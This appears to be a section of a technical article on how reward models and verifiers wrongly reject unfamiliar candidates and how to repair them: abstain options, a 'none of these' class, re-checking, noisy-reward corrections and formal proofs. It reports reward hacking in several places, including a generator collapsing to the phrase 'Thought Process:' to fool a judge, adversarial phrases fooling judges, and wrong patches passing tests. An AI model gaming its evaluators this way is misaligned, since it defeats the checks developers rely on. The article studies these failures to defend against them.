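When an audit shows that an evaluator wrongly rejects unfamiliar candidates, making it more lenient can reduce those rejections but also let in bad candidates. If a generator learns from the scores, there is a good argument for leaving the evaluator strict.

### Why strictness can be worth keeping

Training pushes a generator toward whatever the evaluator scores highly, including outputs that get high scores by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized a generator against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's rose at first and then fell.

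Newer evaluators have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a generator trained against a language-model judge until 94% of its outputs were the bare phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another study they cover, five of ten training runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. In a third, researchers used a process reward model's score as the reward for whole solutions, and a small generator's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%.

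An evaluator that rejected everything unfamiliar would have given no reward to empty outputs and bare phrases, which look nothing like real solutions, so training would not have reinforced them. Unfamiliar junk is also much easier to produce than unfamiliar good work. In the worked example at the start, a fifth of the unfamiliar candidates were good, but that was while they received almost no reward. If the evaluator began to accept them all, training could fill the category with junk, and an earlier audit wouldn't show it. Wrongful acceptances often do more harm in training than wrongful rejections, as the theory of noisy rewards also suggests.

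The argument is weaker when nothing learns from the scores. A chemist who picks ten crystals from a ranked list doesn't change the program that proposed them. The argument also supports withholding a reward, which doesn't require discarding the candidate. A system can give an unfamiliar proof a reward of zero and still set it aside for someone to check. If an evaluator outputs both a reward r and an uncertainty u, developers can make it strict by using r − βu as the reward, and use u to decide what to check. An evaluator that confidently rejects unfamiliar candidates is just as strict, but it doesn't show which ones need checking.

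### Making "don't know" the default answer

Evaluators often give an average answer when a candidate is unfamiliar, so one repair is to change that answer. Kang and colleagues did this with the image network described earlier, which learned to predict a reward of +1 for the right label and −4 for a wrong one. They added an option to abstain, worth 0, and the system chose the option with the highest predicted reward. On unfamiliar pictures, the predicted rewards for the labels drift toward their average of −3.5, so abstaining has the highest predicted reward, even though the network saw no unfamiliar pictures in training.

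On four image datasets, the reward-predicting network and an ordinary classifier earned similar rewards for familiar pictures. As the pictures became less familiar, the network abstained more often, while the classifier almost never did, and the gap in rewards widened. Kang and colleagues also built a reference system with a confidence threshold tuned on the unfamiliar pictures. The reward-predicting network came closer to that system than to the ordinary classifier. Kang and colleagues say their method probably isn't better than the best existing methods.

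The same rewards can fail in an evaluator that chooses between accepting and rejecting. If only 2% of its training examples are good, rejecting every candidate earns an average of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−4) = 0.90, which is more than abstaining earns.

| Good training examples | Average reward for accepting | For rejecting | For abstaining | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Abstain |
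| 2% | −3.9 | +0.9 | 0 | Reject |

Developers can make abstaining the default by raising the penalty for a wrongful rejection above 49, the number of bad examples for each good one. The evaluator then rejects a candidate only when its estimated chance of being good is below about 2%. This adds no wrongful acceptances by itself, because the rule for accepting stays the same. But someone has to judge the candidates it abstains on, including many ordinary bad ones that it used to reject because their estimated chance of being good was only 3% or 5%.

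Balancing the training set also makes abstaining the default, but it inflates the high scores. With rewards of +1 and −4, the evaluator accepts anything it scores above 0.8. If 2% of real candidates are good, a candidate scored 0.8 by an evaluator trained on a balanced set has only about a 7.5% chance of being good, so most borderline acceptances would be bad. Developers would have to raise the cut-off to about 0.995 to make that chance 80%.

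An abstain option helps only if the evaluator's predictions drift toward their average on unfamiliar candidates. An evaluator trained on labels that mark unusual candidates as bad will instead predict a high reward for rejecting them. Kang and colleagues tested the option only on images, so its value for proofs or programs is unknown.

### A class for "none of these"

An evaluator that extrapolates needs a different default, because its logits keep growing with distance from the data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra class that means "none of these". Where an ordinary logit uses the features φ(x), the extra class uses their squares:

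z_none = w · φ(x)² + b, with every weight in w greater than zero

As the features grow, the squared terms outgrow all the others. Suppose there is one feature, φ, the logit for "reject" is 3φ, and the logit for "none of these" is 0.1φ² − 5. At φ = 10 the logits are 30 and 5, so the evaluator rejects. At φ = 40 they are 120 and 155, so it answers "none of these". Rashid and colleagues prove that as an input moves away from the data, confidence in the original classes can't approach 100%. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class, "none of these", eventually has the highest logit for almost any input.

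The guarantee matters only where features can grow without limit, so it would add little to an evaluator whose layer normalization bounds them, such as one built on a language model. If an unfamiliar candidate's features shrink, as in Kang and colleagues' networks, their squares shrink faster, and the extra class's logit approaches its bias term.

For inputs closer to the training data, Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on a separate set of outliers. Outlier Exposure, an older method, also uses outliers, but trains the network to spread its confidence on them evenly over the ordinary classes. In a two-class illustration by Rashid and colleagues, a network trained with Outlier Exposure was less confident just outside the data but became confident again farther away.

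Outliers for training a proof evaluator are hard to choose. Shuffled text would teach it to recognize junk, but a coherent proof by a new method doesn't look like junk. If the outliers are well chosen, the extra "none of these" class should add few wrongful acceptances, since putting a candidate there doesn't accept it. But the class doesn't separate good unfamiliar candidates from bad ones, so a judge still has to.

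### Adding good unfamiliar candidates

An evaluator needs examples of both good and bad unfamiliar candidates to tell them apart by itself. How many it needs depends on how much contrary evidence was in its training data. The two Beta distributions in the first section both had a mean of 0.02, but one was based on 50 cases and the other on 5,000. Twelve new good examples would raise the first estimate to 0.21, while the second would need 1,125 to reach 0.20. Networks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the contrast probably holds. A few dozen examples might be enough for a kind of proof that was missing from the training data. If the training data instead contains thousands of proofs of that kind wrongly labeled "bad", correcting or removing those labels makes more sense. Gupta and Joshi report that when reference answers were wrong, checking them again was the only remedy that worked.

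The new data should include bad candidates of the same kind as the good ones. If every added proof that uses probability is correct, the evaluator may learn to accept any proof that begins with a random variable, and a generator trained on its scores may learn to begin its proofs that way.

Developers also need fresh labels on the generator's current outputs, because the evaluator's old training data become less relevant as the generator changes. The best evidence on this repair concerns wrongful acceptances. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers fine-tuned a judge on phrases that had fooled it. This cut the average number of wrongful acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search found phrases that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time. Training on examples of wrongful rejections would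 probably also correct only the kinds of error in the new data.

The choice of which outputs to label can affect how much the labels help. In a study of training by majority vote, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. Developers still need a random sample to estimate how often the evaluator is wrong, so they may need to label both targeted and random outputs.

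### Checking rejections again

Developers can leave the evaluator unchanged and have a second one re-examine its rejections. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, tested this on a rule-based checker that compares math answers with a reference. In their audit, mentioned earlier, 38.5% of the rejected answers proved correct. Two language models had to agree that an answer was correct, and the researchers checked 200 such answers by hand and found one mistake.

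TinyV is a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to detect wrongful rejections. It takes as input the problem, the reference answer and the rejected answer, and runs only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer. When used to train two Qwen generators, it increased computation by about 6% and raised their average accuracy by 2.6 and 2.8 points.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, change in points | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, change in points |
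|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.0 | +6.4 |
| MATH | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| AMC | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| Olympiad problems | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Average | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, which Xu, Li and colleagues assembled from problems whose answers are hard to verify. They also chose training problems on which the rule-based checker had wrongly rejected correct answers. The changes on the other tests were small, and the two changes on AMC amount to one problem and four problems. But the rule-based checker also graded those tests, so the scores may understate the improvement.

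Gupta and Joshi point out that the rate at which TinyV accepts wrong answers went unreported. The damage from such errors depends on how many of the rejected candidates are good. Suppose a second check accepts 90% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. Among 1,000 rejections like those in the TinyV study, it would recover about 347 right answers and let in about 31 wrong ones. In the worked example, only 22 of the 974 rejected candidates are good, so the check would recover 20 good candidates and let in 48 bad ones. Applying the check only to unfamiliar rejections would keep out most of those bad candidates, as in the earlier routing example.

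A later test of TinyV was less encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to re-check about a tenth of a rule-based checker's rejections. Three of the four generators they trained this way were less accurate than when trained with the rule alone. Xu, Li and colleagues describe the training problems as having easily verified answers, so there may have been fewer wrongful rejections to find. Yet TinyV overturned 23% of the rejections it re-checked during one generator's training. Some of the answers it accepted may have been wrong, though Cai and colleagues did not measure this.

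More accurate second checks have also brought only modest gains. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that was far more accurate than the Math-Verify library but improved training by only 0.8 points. Another system, which used a model to back up the rules, gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. They also describe using a process reward model only when every attempt at a problem has failed, which avoided the exploitation that occurred when the same kind of model supplied the main reward.

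TinyV mostly corrects errors about an answer's form, and it needs a reference answer, which a new theorem or design doesn't have. Its results are good evidence for re-checking answers that were rejected when their form was unexpected, but much weaker evidence for re-checking new ideas.

### Correcting the training update

Another repair changes how training uses the verdicts. Let ρ₀ be the rate at which a check accepts wrong answers and ρ₁ the rate at which it rejects right ones. Cai and colleagues' backward correction replaces each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

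r̂ = (r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

The denominator is Youden's index J. If ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, the check accepts 10% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. An accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect check. But when J is small, dividing by it makes the individual rewards very large and the training unstable.

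The forward correction needs only ρ₁. It multiplies each answer's contribution to the update by

- ρ₁ if the check accepts the answer
- ρ₁ − 1 if the check rejects it

With the same error rates, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. Right answers get an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0, and wrong ones get −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which shifts probability toward right ones. Neither correction works with GRPO's usual normalization, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Both corrections are linear in the original reward, so normalizing would cancel them.

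To estimate ρ₁ during training, Cai and colleagues have a language model re-check a random 10% of rejections. Suppose a batch has 300 acceptances and 700 rejections, and the model overturns 7 of the 70 it re-checks. Multiplying by ten gives an estimated 70 wrongful rejections, so ρ₁ is about 70/(70 + 300), or 0.19. The estimate assumes that the original acceptances and the model's reversals are all correct.

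The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the trained generators on six math benchmarks.

| Generator | Rule-based checker | Some rejections re-checked | Re-checks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the rule alone. Using a language model's verdicts as the whole reward did worse than the rule for every generator and left Llama less accurate than before training.

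El Mansouri and colleagues used the backward correction with error rates they had measured beforehand. With AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct answers, the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. A small Qwen model gained 2.3 points.

The Llama result came from a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. According to the correction's formula, it then only divides every advantage by J. For AceMath-7B-RM, J is 0.588, so every advantage becomes 1.7 times as large. This can help because the penalty for drifting from the original model stays the same. But training also pushes wrongly rejected attempts down harder. If the reward model accepts four of eight attempts, the advantage of a wrongly rejected one changes from −0.50 to −0.85.

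Both corrections assume that the check is equally likely to reject any right answer. A correct method that the check always rejects breaks this assumption. In the example above, the forward correction gives the new method −0.8 every time, while wrong answers average −0.7 because the check accepts a tenth of them. The backward correction gives the new method −0.14, while wrong answers average 0. In both cases, training treats the correct new method as slightly worse than the average wrong answer.

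Cai and colleagues describe the remaining error with a formula:

E[wG | R] = E[w | R] · E[G | R] + Cov(w, G | R)

w is the weight an answer receives from its verdict, G is the direction in which the answer would move the generator, and R is whether the answer is right. The corrections account for the product but not the covariance, which matters when an answer's style or method affects both its verdict and the direction of the update.

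They also tested a mild violation of the assumption. A simulated check rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Average accuracy was 17.6% without a correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. But the check still accepted more than half of the right answers in every format. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the forward correction failed when the wrong reference answers came from the generator's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates.

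### Checks that don't depend on resemblance

Unlike the other repairs, running a program or formally checking a proof avoids the problem, because the result doesn't depend on how familiar the method is. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the proof dates from October 18, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. Lean checks whether each step follows, so it applies the same test to new and old methods.

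Formal checks can also guide training. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that used a generator's majority answer as the reference only if a Lean proof supported it. In one comparison, training this way averaged 35.40% accuracy on nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56% from training on known correct answers.

But the formal statement may mistranslate the problem. An audit of five formal benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. One system that translates answers automatically before proving them had a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A missing Lean proof may mean only that nobody has managed the translation, so a system should record it as "no verdict". Even a correct formal proof doesn't show that the theorem is useful or interesting.

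Program tests leave more unchecked. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that between about 20% and 67% of the programs that passed public tests were wrong, depending on the benchmark. A failed test reliably showed an error, because the tests checked conditions that any correct program must meet.

Xu, He and colleagues therefore train only on rejections. Their method lowers the probability of rejected attempts, more strongly when more attempts in the group have passed, and never directly rewards an attempt for passing. For Qwen3-4B, average coverage at 16 attempts across five benchmarks rose from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% under GRPO. Training only on rejections makes sense when they are reliable, but it would be a poor choice with an evaluator that confidently rejects unfamiliar work, because a wrongful rejection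 could make a new method less likely and no acceptance could directly make it more likely.

When a solution can't be checked by running it, a language model can look for a specific error instead of judging whether the whole solution is right. Xu, He and colleagues had Qwen3-4B do this with its own answers to olympiad problems. About 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, and their figures imply that it rejected less than 1% of the right ones. But it failed to flag 87.5% of the wrong answers, so this method reduces wrongful rejections while giving up most of the protection against bad candidates.

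A generator can also learn to exploit an exact check. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. But in a study of AI agents, stricter graders cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing how often the agents completed their tasks.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

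Suppose a candidate has probability p of being good. Missing a good candidate costs M, and accepting a bad one costs A. Rejecting costs pM on average and accepting costs (1 − p)A, so accepting is cheaper when

p > A / (A + M)

If missing a good candidate is ten times as bad as accepting a bad one, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. An unfamiliar candidate scored 0.02 falls below it. But in the worked example, 19 of the 99 rejected unfamiliar candidates are good, so their average probability of being good is actually 0.19, well above the threshold. Developers should take p for such a group from an audit, because the evaluator's score is in doubt.

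A third option is to send candidates to a stronger judge. In this example, each missed good candidate carries a penalty of 10 and each call to the judge a penalty of 0.5. As before, the judge accepts 90% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. The table gives the total penalty for each way of handling the 99 candidates.

| Cost of accepting a bad candidate | Reject all 99 | Accept all 99 | Send all 99 to the judge |
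|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 190 | 40 | 70.5 |
| 5 | 190 | 400 | 88.5 |
| 50 | 190 | 4,000 | 268.5 |

Accepting everything gives the lowest total loss if the loss from each bad candidate accepted is below about 0.9, and rejecting everything does if it is above about 30. Between those values, using the judge is better than either. A team that only wants suggestions for engineers to review may be near the top of the table. A team that trains a generator on the accepted candidates is probably nearer the bottom, because one wrongly accepted candidate can lead to many more bad ones of the same kind.

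The best choice can change as the generator changes. If accepting a bad candidate counts as a loss of 5, using the judge gives a lower total loss than rejecting all 99 candidates, as long as more than about 8 of them are good. In the audit described earlier, the 95% interval for the number of good candidates in this group was about 12 to 28, so using the judge is better throughout that range. If a later audit finds fewer than 8, rejecting them all becomes the better choice again.
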